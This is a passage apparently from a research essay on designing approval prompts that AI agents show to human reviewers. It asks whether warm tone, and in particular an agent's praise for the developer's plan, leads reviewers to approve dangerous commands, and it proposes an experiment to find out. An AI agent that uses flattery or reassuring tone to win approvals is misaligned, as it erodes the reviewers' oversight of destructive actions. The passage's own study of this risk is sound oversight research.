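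This applies only partly to approval prompts. A designer can make a photograph less disturbing while keeping much of the evidence, but the alarming part of a delete command is usually the evidence itself. Printing "delete" in pale grey, for example, would make the prompt less alarming but would also make its most important word easier to miss.

The idea applies better to features that reassure without informing, such as a friendly greeting, a cheerful icon or an agent's praise for the developer's plan. None of the experiments above changed a screen's emotional tone while keeping its facts the same, so they can't show whether removing such features would prevent mistakes. Researchers could find out by running the comparison of warm and flat messages proposed earlier, with the consequence statement as the new screen. If warm messages led to more wrong approvals even when the statement made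 the danger plain, designers would have to control how agents talk to reviewers as well as show the facts.
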